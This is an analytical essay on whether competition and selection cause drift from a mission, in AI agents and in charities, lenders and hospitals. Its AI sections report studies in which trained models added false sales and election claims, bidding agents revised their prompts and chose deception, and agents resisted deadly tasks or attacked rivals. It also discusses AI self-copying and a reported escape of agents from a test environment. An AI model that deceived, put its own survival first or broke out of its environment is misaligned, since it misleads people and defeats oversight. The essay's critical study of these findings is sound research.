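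El and Zou then trained models in two ways. The simpler method made the model more likely to write messages like the one most of the audience chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. They compared each trained model with its original version on new subjects, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. Its second column shows the trained model's share of the audience's choices, in percentage points above 50%.

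| Task and model | Gain in share | Type of false content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

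In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. The models made such claims even though they had been instructed to stay truthful.

El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. With two models, two kinds of training and five measures, they made 20 comparisons. The rate of problem content rose in 18 of them. The exceptions were both for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by 15% with the simpler training and 29% with text feedback.

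The increases are often large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, an increase of about 31 false posts per thousand. For Llama's sales pitches, the increase was about three per thousand. That could still matter to a company that sends millions of pitches, and a consumer regulator would object to each additional case.

El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training and the deception figure from text feedback. With the simpler training, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The summary's election figures also combine results from different models.

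Some of the false content didn't seem to persuade the audience, either. With the simpler training, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its share of sales rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, some of the increase in misrepresentation could come from any additional training. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would show how much, as the neutral control did for the arithmetic agents.

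When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This is evidence that optimizing a model to persuade simulated customers can also make it more persuasive to real ones. The comparison doesn't show whether customers would come back after finding that a claim was false, such as the claim that the watch case was silicone.

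### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied agents that bid for contracts and then revised their own prompts. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and private details of what the bidders could really do. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and an auditor, which saw the private details and counted false claims. After a session, the agent reviewed what both bidders had said, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its prompt.

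Before any revision, agents whose instructions did not mention deception already made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, depending on which of six models they used. They won only 2–10% of contracts. After revising their instructions, they made false claims in 90–98% of sessions and won 20–48% of contracts.

Revision made the agents better at winning, but it is less clear that deception was the reason. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, while its average number of false claims per session rose only from 3.62 to 3.74. The share of turns containing false claims did rise, from 52% to 68%, and the claims may have become more convincing. The revised bids may also have improved in honest ways, such as by answering the client's request more directly.

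Ying and colleagues also told some agents to look for honest strategies when revising and others to look for deceptive ones. Gemini agents in the honest group won every contract, but they still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, so the result doesn't show that strict honesty wins. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, however, revised Qwen agents guided towards deception won every time, while those guided towards honesty won 67% of the time.

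The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once most of a population uses it, a few agents with a different strategy can't spread. The experiment could not show this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no agent was replaced by a copy of another. Ying and colleagues set the one-revision limit to exclude long-term drift. A test of stability would let successful bidders multiply over many rounds and then introduce a few honest bidders. It would also need clients who remember which bidders failed to deliver, since this could give honest bidders an advantage. The results are better evidence that frontier models of 2025 readily made false claims when bidding than that they learned to do so by competing.

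Intent also matters more here than in the arithmetic markets. Gemini agents without guidance explicitly chose deception in their written reflections in 80% of turns, whereas no arithmetic agent wrote down a plan to be inaccurate. An auditor who read the Gemini agents' reflections could have caught the problem.

### Shared goals and threats to survival

If competition causes drift, one possible remedy is to make the whole group's success each agent's goal. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five agents over 30 rounds. The agents used energy for every token and earned it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out stopped working until another donated energy to it. Two agents ran on larger models, which used more energy per token. One version of the instructions told each agent to maximize its own energy, and the other told it to maximize the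 total energy of all five.

No agent donated energy under the individual goal. Under the shared goal, one of the smaller agents used 29% of its actions to donate, and three others donated less often. Almost all the donated energy went to the two agents with larger models, which kept running out. The donations kept those two working longer, but two of the smaller agents, which had always survived under the individual goal, ran out of energy in some runs.

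The donations were probably a mistake. Under the shared goal, the larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units of energy per unit spent, so reviving them tended to reduce the total that the agents were supposed to maximize. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated. A charity that cares about the whole mission could make the same mistake by rescuing a failing rival that provides fewer meals per dollar.

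This experiment tested instructions rather than selection, because no agent was copied. The models were small, and each version had only five runs. But the results suggest a problem for a designer who relies on shared goals. Agents that give away resources are more likely to run out themselves, so if the operator replaced failed agents with copies of survivors, selection could remove the donors and leave agents that ignore the group.

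An assigned task can also conflict with an agent's survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this by telling an agent to fetch treasure on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food. When the path was safe, seven of eight models always followed the instruction, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. When the path crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 83% of the time, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied 33% of the time.

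Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as evidence of a survival instinct learned from human writing. The explanation may be simpler, since an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure cannot complete the task. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few trials per model. Small changes in wording also affected the results. In another test, where two agents had too little energy to last long, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials. Adding a sentence that called the situation a game cut this to 17%.

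A dangerous task could select for agents that refuse it, whatever their motives. Suppose some agents in a population comply and die while others refuse and survive. If the operator refills the population with copies of the survivors, only agents that refuse will remain. The operator could avoid this by replacing each lost agent with a copy of that agent, just as a funder might cover the losses of a charity that takes on the hardest clients.

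### Whether AI evolves outside experiments

In all these experiments, people set the rules and decided which agents could be copied. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AI companies already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replied that current AI is more like a domesticated animal, because people choose which systems to keep and want obedient, helpful ones. They agreed that AI could be a grave danger if it went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

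In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction but were more worried. In "breeder" scenarios, people choose the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without anyone's control. Müller and colleagues think current practices are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have centralized and absolute control over the reproduction of AI systems.

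Müller and colleagues think that when many people copy and modify AI systems, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*), since users, hobbyists and rivals all want different things. A developer may select for obedience, but a platform that uses the model may then select for whatever holds people's attention. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and their varied tastes produced variety. If a company breeds AI to be addictive, Boudry says, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes.

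The arithmetic markets are a useful test of this argument. They were breeder settings, since the researchers wrote the payment rules and the program did all the copying, and no agent escaped or became hard to control. Yet the token market produced wrong answers, which nobody running it wanted. Boudry is right that human preferences drive this kind of selection, but it can also produce traits that people don't want. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs, for example, also got dogs with breathing problems. A field of AI agents could drift in the same way while remaining under human control.

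Another disagreement is about whether people can keep control as they select for ability. Müller and colleagues point out that a cow's milk yield has little to do with how easy the cow is to control, whereas intelligence might help an AI system evade control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program can only play chess, while an agent may be able to write code and use other computers. But it shows that ability in one domain doesn't have to come with a desire for independence.

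In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some without explicit instructions and others by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but believe such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They argue that regulators should act before the evidence is conclusive, because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible.

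Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judge by behaviour, but notes that farmers did so for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also objects that excessive caution does harm, such as the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. On deception, he argues that a model gains nothing from producing false statements, because they do not affect whether it is copied. That was true of the agents that bid for contracts, which Ying and colleagues never copied, but it would not be true if an operator copied whichever agent won the most contracts.

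A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is evidence that today's AI systems are not thoroughly domesticated. But it was not evolution, because the agents did not reproduce.

Researchers also disagree about whether selfishness is the right thing to worry about. Ramsey and Tao answered in the title of a 2026 article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The token market fits that claim, since its agents became nearly useless to buyers though they had no interest in their own survival.

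Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem settings until it can be measured. Based on the conditions for selection, an inspector could check whether agents can start copies without a person's approval, whether those copies keep changes made to their parents, and whether the agents that earn the most are copied the most. In the arithmetic markets, copies did keep their parents' changes and the top earners were copied the most, but no agent could copy itself. Boudry wants a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, as do Müller and colleagues.

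## Checking the prediction against charities, lenders and hospitals

Evidence about real fields comes from surveys, accounts and occasional changes in policy, because researchers can't rerun a country's charities under a different payment rule as they can a population of AI agents. To show that competition for funding favours growth over the mission, a study has to measure how strongly organizations compete, what they achieve for the mission, and which of them then grow, shrink or close. Most studies cover only one or two of these. Several found that organizations behaved differently where competition was stronger, which suggests internal change. Very few tracked funding afterwards, so there is little direct evidence of selection.

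### Charities that choose easier clients

Creaming, or choosing the clients most likely to succeed, can improve a charity's reported results while reducing what it achieves for its mission. Suppose a job-training charity earns a fee for each client who finds work. Of 100 clients with recent experience, 50 find jobs, but 45 would have found them without help. Of 100 clients who have been out of work for years, 15 find jobs, and 5 would have found them without help. If both groups cost the same to train, the charity earns more than three times as much from the experienced clients, but it helps twice as many people into work by training the others, 10 rather than 5.

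In *More Easy to Serve Inc* (2025), Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues surveyed nonprofit executives in 2022 in Belgium, Sweden and the United States, which they chose as three different kinds of welfare state. Belgium's government works closely with a large nonprofit sector, most Swedish nonprofits are volunteer associations for leisure, sport or religion, and American nonprofits provide many public services at arm's length from the government. The executives rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that their organization sometimes puts easy-to-reach people ahead of people with more complex demands. Of the 751 who answered, 20% agreed to some extent, 19% were neutral and the rest disagreed.

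The executives also rated how strongly they competed for income with other nonprofits, government agencies and businesses. Suykens and colleagues added the three ratings into a scale from 3 to 12. Each extra point on this scale was associated with 0.13 points more creaming, after they controlled for country, type of work and other differences. An organization that reported the strongest possible competition would therefore score about 1.2 points higher on creaming than one that reported none. Reported creaming was also higher among organizations that earned more of their income from sales and investments, with roughly one point separating those that earned all of it this way from those that earned none. Both links are modest, and the full model explained only 11% of the variation in creaming scores.

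Two results contradicted the researchers' expectations. Organizations that felt their government treated them as contractors, or checked their output closely, reported no more creaming than others. Organizations that used business methods such as performance indicators reported slightly less of it, although critics often blame such methods for drift.

The survey took place at a single date, so it can't show that creaming increased. At least three histories would produce the same answers. Charities may have turned to easier clients as competition grew. Charities that served the hardest clients may have closed where money was tight, so that only their rivals were left to answer the survey. Or charities that had always served easier clients may have set up in crowded fields. Older organizations reported slightly more creaming, which could mean that creaming helps a charity survive, or that charities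 settle into serving familiar people. (The paper's printed scale gives newer organizations higher numbers, which would reverse this result, but the average score is more plausible if the scale is printed backwards.)

The answers are also self-reported, so executives who are ashamed of creaming may deny it. Those who feel under pressure may report both fierce competition and painful compromises, which would link the two answers even if their organizations were no different from others. Between 12% and 18% of the organizations contacted in each country completed the survey. Outside social services, choosing easier clients may also be legitimate, since a youth orchestra can reasonably concentrate on children who want to play. The survey is good evidence that creaming and perceived competition are correlated in three very different countries, but only weak evidence that one causes the other.

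### What government contracts pay for

Studies of job programmes suggest why the amount of government contracting did not predict creaming. Britain's Work Programme paid contractors to get unemployed people into work and let the contractors choose their methods. Bidders offered discounts to win contracts, and their payments then depended on results. According to research that Suykens and colleagues review, contractors "creamed" the people most likely to find jobs and "parked" the rest, giving them little attention. Greer, Schulte and Symon found the same practice in Britain and Germany. Some employers paid front-line staff a low basic wage plus a bonus for each person they placed in work.

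The Work Programme paid contractors more for people in groups that the government considered harder to help. Contractors could still pick the people who were easiest to help within each group, and Rees, Whitworth and Carter subtitled their assessment "Differential payments, same old problem". In Australia, Gallet found that Christian organizations had tried to deal with all of a jobseeker's problems, but competition for contracts and payment by results led them to concentrate on the services their contracts specified.

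These studies rely largely on interviews in programmes known for strong financial pressure, so they explain how creaming happens better than how often it happens. They also contain a rare sign of selection among providers. When Britain moved to large contracts that covered every stage of the service, for-profit companies took on much more of the work. Many nonprofits lacked the staff, specialized in one stage, or refused to take the financial risk. The contracts therefore favoured large organizations that were willing to take that risk, regardless of what they achieved for jobseekers.

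A 2011 study by Roger Bennett and Sharmila Savani examined British charities that depended on government contracts. Asplund, in *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded*, cites it as evidence that contracts push charities far outside their original missions, and notes that three of the charities accepted drift as "a fact of life". Suykens and colleagues cite the same study more hopefully, as showing that charities made the government depend on them. Both accounts can be true, since a charity that has taken on work it did not plan can still bargain over its next contract if the government depends on it. A manager's acceptance of drift is evidence about attitudes, but it does not show whether the change helped or harmed the people the charity serves.

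Asplund also gives an insider's account of Lava Mae, which brought mobile showers to homeless people in California. It refused money that came with conditions, and Asplund believes this made it unsustainable in the long run. If so, funders selected against a charity because it protected its mission, and a survey of surviving charities would miss such a case. But this is a single case, told by someone who opposes conditional funding, and organizations fail for many reasons.

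The American aid cuts of 2025 could provide a larger test. In March of that year, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency. Many charities lost funding at the same time, for reasons that had little to do with how well each one was run. Researchers could examine whether the charities that later closed, merged or survived differed in what they had achieved per dollar before the cuts. Counting closures alone would not show whether there was drift, because the charities that closed might have been better or worse than average. Researchers would also need to compare charities that do the same kind of work, since the government spared some kinds of aid more than others.

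### Loan size as a sign of drift

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people ordinary banks tend to turn away. Most began as charities or with charitable backing, and many now also raise money from investors. In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) trace the worry about drift to 1992, when the Bolivian charity PRODEM turned its lending into a bank owned by shareholders. The worry grew when a share sale by the Mexican lender Compartamos made a handful of people about $450 million.

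Researchers often use a lender's average loan as a sign of whom it serves, because poorer people usually borrow less. The measure also reflects lenders' incentive to make larger loans. A loan of $1,000 takes little more staff time than a loan of $100, but earns ten times as much interest at the same rate. Armendáriz and Szafarz adopted loan size as a measure of poverty when defining mission drift in microfinance, but only "for the sake of argument".

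CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains why a rising average loan size does not prove drift. CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, notes that a lender keeps a client's first loans small to limit its own risk and offers more once the client has repaid. The size of a first loan therefore reflects the lender's caution more than the client's poverty.

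The same practice can hide drift. Suppose every client borrows $100 in the first year, $200 in the second and $300 in the third, and then leaves. If the lender recruits the same number of people each year, its average loan is $200. If recruitment then grows by 44% a year, newcomers make up a larger share of clients and the average falls to about $176. The lender could then recruit somewhat richer people, who take larger first loans, without raising the average above its old level.

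Mersland and Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries, using outside rating agencies' figures from 1998 to 2008. The median of the lenders' average loan sizes was $332, after adjustment for local prices. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999 and did not rise with a lender's age, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Group lending and rural lending, two other signs of service to the poor, became more common. The only sign of drift was that fewer lenders reported a preference for lending to women.

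Mersland and Strøm then examined what made loans larger. Average loan size rose with both profit and operating cost per client, but more strongly with cost. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread among lenders) in cost per client went with a rise of 0.85 standard deviations in loan size, compared with 0.54 for profit per client. They conclude that pursuing profit pushes lenders towards richer clients, but that greater efficiency had offset this. An inefficient lender that isn't seeking profit may still need to make larger loans to cover its costs.

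This is good evidence that the typical lender had not moved to larger loans by 2008, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the averages count every lender equally. For example, two lenders might have 1,000 clients each, with average loans of $200 and $1,000. If the second triples its number of clients, the average across lenders stays at $600, while the average across clients rises from $600 to $800. Selection of this kind would have moved the field towards larger loans without affecting the main result. The sample may also be unusual, since lenders sought ratings mainly to attract outside money.

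Later studies have looked at clients more directly. A 2022 study by Sangwan and Nayak, cited by Suykens and colleagues, found that Indian lenders favoured wealthier, younger and non-farming borrowers, whom they considered more likely to repay. *Social - financial synergies and legitimacy strategies in microfinance social enterprises* reviews 38 articles from 2014 to 2025 on how lenders balance their financial and social aims. Reviews of this kind select articles because they discuss mission drift or legitimacy, so the number that report drift doesn't show how common it is.

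### Competition among lenders

None of the evidence from Mersland and Strøm's sample measures competition. McIntosh and Wydick argued in 2005 that competition could harm the poorest clients by ending cross-subsidy, in which a lender uses its gains on some clients to cover its losses on others. For example, a lender would break even with 50 better-off clients, who each bring in a profit of $20 a year, and 50 poor clients, who each cost it $20. If a rival attracted 25 of the better-off clients, the lender would have to drop 25 poor ones to break even again. Its average loan and its profit per client would not change, but half of the poor clients would have lost their lender.

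McIntosh and Wydick's model also predicts that when lenders don't know what their clients owe elsewhere, impatient borrowers take loans from several lenders at once. Repayment then falls, and terms get worse for everyone.

Mersland and Strøm reply that the model assumes a fixed number of clients, while the number in their sample grew by 44% a year. They add that competition would affect loan size through profits, which they had already taken into account. The first point is persuasive while a market is expanding, but less so once most people who want a loan have one. The second is doubtful, because in the example the lender drops poor clients without any lasting change in its profit.

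Competition from ordinary banks seems to have a different effect. *Banks and Microbanks* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2013) found that microfinance lenders made smaller loans and reached more women where banks had a larger presence in the economy. The pattern was especially strong among lenders that used commercial funding and lent to individuals, the kind critics most expect to drift. A 2009 version of the study tested whether differences in regulation or banking structure could explain the pattern, and found little support for either.

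A likely explanation is that banks attract clients who can handle larger loans, so the smaller lenders look for business where banks don't go. Banks don't claim the same mission, so this competition comes from outside the field, and it may push the smaller lenders back towards their purpose. However, the average loan would also fall if banks took the biggest borrowers and the smaller lenders recruited no more poor people. Comparing the number of poor clients before and after a bank arrives would show which of these happened.

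Investors may still favour lenders with richer clients. In 2008, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch found that lenders to the poorest customers charged the highest fees but also had particularly high costs, partly because their loans were so small. They inferred that investors seeking the highest profit would have limited interest in most of these lenders. If such investors provide most of the money for expansion, lenders with richer clients should grow faster. Testing this prediction about selection would require data on each lender's growth as well as its clients' poverty.

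### Hospitals under price pressure

American hospitals provide better evidence because they publish detailed records and compete with several kinds of rivals. *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz* (2025) reports that about 58% of community hospitals are nonprofit, 24% are for-profit, and governments run the rest. Nonprofit hospitals pay no federal income tax, and in return the government expects them to benefit their communities. One traditional benefit is uncompensated care, the treatment of people who cannot pay.

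In the early 1980s, California allowed insurers to bargain with hospitals over prices and send patients to the cheaper ones. The economist Jonathan Gruber showed in 1994 that uncompensated care then fell faster where hospitals faced more competition. Hospitals had been paying for this care with earnings from insured patients, and competition reduced those earnings. Because the pressure came from a statewide rule change, the study is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey from one date. It shows that price competition can reduce mission output within hospitals, but not whether the more generous hospitals shrank relative to their rivals.

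Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, examined a different kind of pressure, the presence of for-profit hospitals nearby. They used 18 years of records from city hospitals, up to 2005, and classified services by how profitable they were. They compared nonprofit hospitals in areas where for-profits had a high share of patients to similar nonprofits elsewhere. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the chance of offering each service differed between the two groups.

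| Service | Type | Difference where for-profits had a high share |
|---|---|---|
| Open heart surgery | Profitable | +4.8 |
| MRI scans | Profitable | +5.8 |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Unprofitable | −5.9 |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Unprofitable | −6.0 |

Home health care and skilled nursing provide a further check because their profitability changed over time. They were most profitable from 1993 to 1997. Nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours were then more likely than other nonprofits to offer these services, and they withdrew more sharply when profits fell. A fixed difference between areas with many for-profits and areas with few, such as richer residents, would not easily explain this pattern.

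Horwitz and Nichols think nonprofit hospitals try to provide as much care as they can afford. For-profit neighbours take some of the best-paying patients, so a nonprofit has to earn more from its other services and give up some that lose money. We would expect a nonprofit that cared about the whole area's health to do the opposite and add psychiatric beds where its neighbours offered none. Nonprofits' operating margins were no different in areas with many for-profit hospitals than in areas with few, which suggests that they changed their services to stay solvent rather than to get richer.

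The main weakness is that hospitals choose where to open, and for-profits may prefer places where demand for heart surgery is already high. Horwitz and Nichols controlled for the age, income, education and other characteristics of local people, and got similar results with several definitions of a hospital's market. They also controlled for the number of hospitals and market concentration, so their result is about the type of competitor a nonprofit faces and doesn't show that having more competitors of any type is harmful.

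According to Horwitz, a more recent study of hospitals from 2004 to 2019 found nonprofits 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and 4.2 points less likely to offer profitable ones. For the two unprofitable services in the table, having many for-profit neighbours made about as much difference to a nonprofit as this gap between the two types of hospital. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and services.

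Mark Duggan's *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* examines how hospitals responded when a Californian programme began to give extra money to those that treated many low-income patients. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profits responded significantly more than nonprofits in areas with few. This supports the finding that for-profit neighbours make nonprofits more sensitive to money. Whether that sensitivity serves the mission depends on what the funder pays for, and here it could, because the money rewarded treating poor patients.

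### Whether less competition would help

Protecting nonprofit hospitals from competition can lead to higher prices, even if competition reduces charity care. American courts have sometimes treated nonprofits leniently when they wanted to merge. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a court allowed the two largest hospitals to merge partly because it believed that nonprofits would not raise prices, but most later studies found that merged nonprofits did raise them.

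Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, asked whether hospitals with more market power use it to help the needy. They studied California from 2001 to 2011 and measured the cost and volume of care for people who couldn't pay. As competition fell, nonprofits were no more likely than for-profits to increase charity care or offer more unprofitable services. They also describe Garmon's study of Texas and Florida from 1999 to 2002, which found that competition and charity care were "if anything, positively related".

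These results can be reconciled with Gruber's, because a hospital that loses its surplus can no longer afford to treat people for free, but one that gains a surplus need not spend it on free care. Research described in Tradeoffs' *How charitable are nonprofit hospitals* (2023) fits this explanation. Between 2012 and 2019, nonprofit hospitals' average profits rose by $16 million, while their average spending on charity care fell by $300,000. Their cash reserves rose by $1.73 for every extra dollar of profit, so they were also saving money from other sources. Part of the fall in charity care probably reflects lower need, because many more Americans had health insurance from 2014. The research also left out other ways hospitals help their communities.

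Competition can therefore damage the mission, and removing the competition may not repair the damage. The evidence gives little reason to expect more charity care from a merger alone, so a regulator that approves one in the hope of getting more should ask for a binding commitment.

### Whether hospitals show selection

For-profit hospitals have not driven out nonprofits. Horwitz and Nichols report that the ownership mix stayed fairly stable from 1988 to 2005, with only a modest rise in the for-profit share. In 2023, nonprofits still accounted for almost 70% of admissions to community hospitals, and for-profits for 17%. Tax exemption may have protected the nonprofits, so the figures don't show what would happen without it.

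Selection could still occur among nonprofits even if their overall share is stable. If a nonprofit hospital with a psychiatric ward shuts down and its patients go to a nonprofit without one, the nonprofit share stays the same but mission output falls. Mas proposes in *The Effect of Managed Care on Hospitals' Provision of Charity Care* that price pressure both makes it harder for hospitals to pay for charity care and threatens their survival. Testing for selection therefore requires keeping closed hospitals in the sample.

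Reports that nonprofit hospitals do too little don't show drift unless they also show that the hospitals once did more. The Lown Institute (2025), using figures for 2020 to 2022 from 20 states, calculated that 54% of nonprofit hospitals received more in tax benefits than they spent on what it considers meaningful community investment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Despite tax breaks, nonprofit hospitals not matching charity care of for-profit counterparts* reports that in 2018 nonprofits provided $2.30 in charity care for every $100 they spent, compared with $3.80 at for-profits and $4.10 at government hospitals. Both sets of figures challenge the case for the tax exemption, but neither includes an earlier date for comparison or measures competition.

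The results on charity care also seem to conflict with Horwitz's finding that nonprofits offer more of the services that lose money. But a hospital may do well on one measure and badly on the other, because charity care depends partly on how many uninsured people live nearby, while a psychiatric ward can lose money on insured patients too. An evaluator should therefore choose between the measures before looking at the results.

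### When keeping the mission brings growth

The best-known argument that a demanding mission can help an organization grow concerns churches. In "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone examined why churches with strict rules on dress, diet or leisure often do better than relaxed ones. A church depends on its members' efforts, but people can enjoy the singing and the company without contributing much. Strict rules put off less committed people, and those who remain attend and give more, which makes membership more valuable to each of them. Iannaccone recognized that a church can also be so strict that hardly anyone joins.

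A charity that turned down conditional grants might benefit in a similar way if its refusal attracted donors who cared about the mission. But the comparison has an important weakness, because people who give to a distant charity usually can't see its services or how committed the other donors are. Church members resemble informed donors because they attend the services they pay for and can see how committed the other members are.

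The sociologist Gerald Marwell questioned both the evidence and the explanation in his 1996 reply to Iannaccone, "We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why". In 2001, Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde calculated that higher birth rates explained about three-quarters of the growth in the share of American Protestants who belonged to conservative denominations. If that is right, strict churches did grow faster, but mainly because their members had more children, and charities cannot grow that way. Even a clear link between strictness and growth would not show that selection had favoured mission output, because strictness describes what a church demands of its members rather than what it achieves.

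Some charities do attract money by showing results. GiveWell, an American organization that estimates what charities achieve per dollar, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to those it rates most highly, so competition for funding favours the mission among the charities it evaluates. But that sum is well under 1% of what Americans give to charity, and it goes mostly to health programmes in poor countries, where researchers can measure results unusually well. Most donors seem to respond less to evidence of results. In Karlan and Wood's trial, scientific evidence did not raise the average gift. The British job programmes also paid for results, but this led to creaming because their measure ignored whether a client would have found work anyway.

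The table lists the main field evidence by design, finding and the mechanism it supports.

| Evidence | Design | Finding | Mechanism shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suykens and colleagues | Survey of executives in three countries at one date | One in five reported creaming, more often where they felt strong competition | A link between competition and creaming; cause unknown |
| British Work Programme | Interviews and case studies | Contractors served the easiest jobseekers; large contracts brought in more for-profit companies | Internal change, with some selection by size |
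| Lava Mae, as told by Asplund | One insider's account | A charity that refused conditional money could not last | Possible selection against protecting the mission |
| Mersland and Strøm | Records of 379 lenders, 1998–2008 | No rise in average loans; higher costs and profits went with larger loans | No general internal change; competition and selection not measured |
| Cull and colleagues | Comparison of lenders where banks had a larger or smaller presence | More banks went with smaller loans and more women clients | Competition from outside the field may favour the mission |
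| Gruber | Change in California's rules on hospital prices | Uncompensated care fell faster in competitive areas | Internal change caused by price competition |
| Horwitz and Nichols | 18 years of hospital records | Nonprofits beside for-profits offered more profitable and fewer unprofitable services | Internal change linked to the type of rival |
| Duggan | Change in payments for treating low-income patients | Nonprofits beside for-profits responded more | Greater sensitivity to money, which can serve the mission |
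| Capps and colleagues | 11 years of Californian hospital records | Nonprofits did not use market power to give more charity care | Less competition does not restore the mission |
| Iannaccone and critics | Comparison of religious groups | Strict churches grew, largely through higher birth rates | Selection for a trait that may not measure the mission |

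## Deciding whether growth first serves the mission

A charity that spends little on its mission this year may have drifted, or it may be following a *growth first* strategy, reinvesting now to spend more on the mission later. An organization that cared only about its mission could choose this strategy, and for decades its accounts would look like those of a rival that only wanted to be large.

Suppose two organizations each start with 100 and earn 7% a year. The first reinvests everything for 50 years and ends with about 2,946. At the end of each year, the second spends 5% of that year's opening balance on the mission, so it grows by 2% a year. After 50 years it has spent about 423 and still holds about 269, or 692 in all.

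At the start, the two organizations together spend 2.5% of their money on the mission each year. By year 50, the first organization holds 92% of the money, and the two together spend 0.4%. In the Price equation, this whole fall counts as selection. The selection term would be the same whether the first organization was about to spend its 2,946 on the mission or never would, so a negative term doesn't show that growth has harmed the mission.

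### How much risk waiting can bear

Growth first achieves more if the organization has more than about a 23% chance (692/2,946) of still holding its mission at year 50. A yearly risk of roughly 2.9% of losing the mission would give it that chance. The table shows the same comparison for other waiting periods.

| Years | Growth first ends with | Steady spender's total, spent and kept | Break-even chance of holding the mission | Yearly risk at break-even |
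|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 387 | 270 | 70% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 2,946 | 692 | 23% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 86,772 | 2,286 | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Over a century, putting growth first can break even although it nearly always fails. A funder that backed 100 such organizations, each at the break-even risk, should expect about 97 of them to lose the mission and keep their money. The calculation treats that money as worth nothing to the mission, but it could harm the mission if the 97 used it to outcompete the other three for staff and donations.

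The table assumes that the steady spender never loses its own mission. If both organizations face the same risk, waiting looks better, because the steady spender might also misuse the money it has kept. Holding 1 for another year turns it into 1.07, so waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the mission that year is below about 6.5%. The right threshold depends on how much of the risk comes from growth itself. If size gives the organization's officials power and careers to protect, as Michels thought, the stricter threshold of 2.9% is closer to the right one.

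### What the example leaves out

The example treats a unit spent in year 50 as equal to a unit spent in year 1. Early spending may do more good, because people tend to get richer and the cheapest ways of helping them run out. According to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, income at the world's 10th percentile rose by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, while shares returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125. If a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, waiting still does more good, but the gain is about 2.5% a year instead of 7%. With these figures, the break-even chance at year 50 rises from 23% to about 50%, which allows a yearly risk of only 1.4%.

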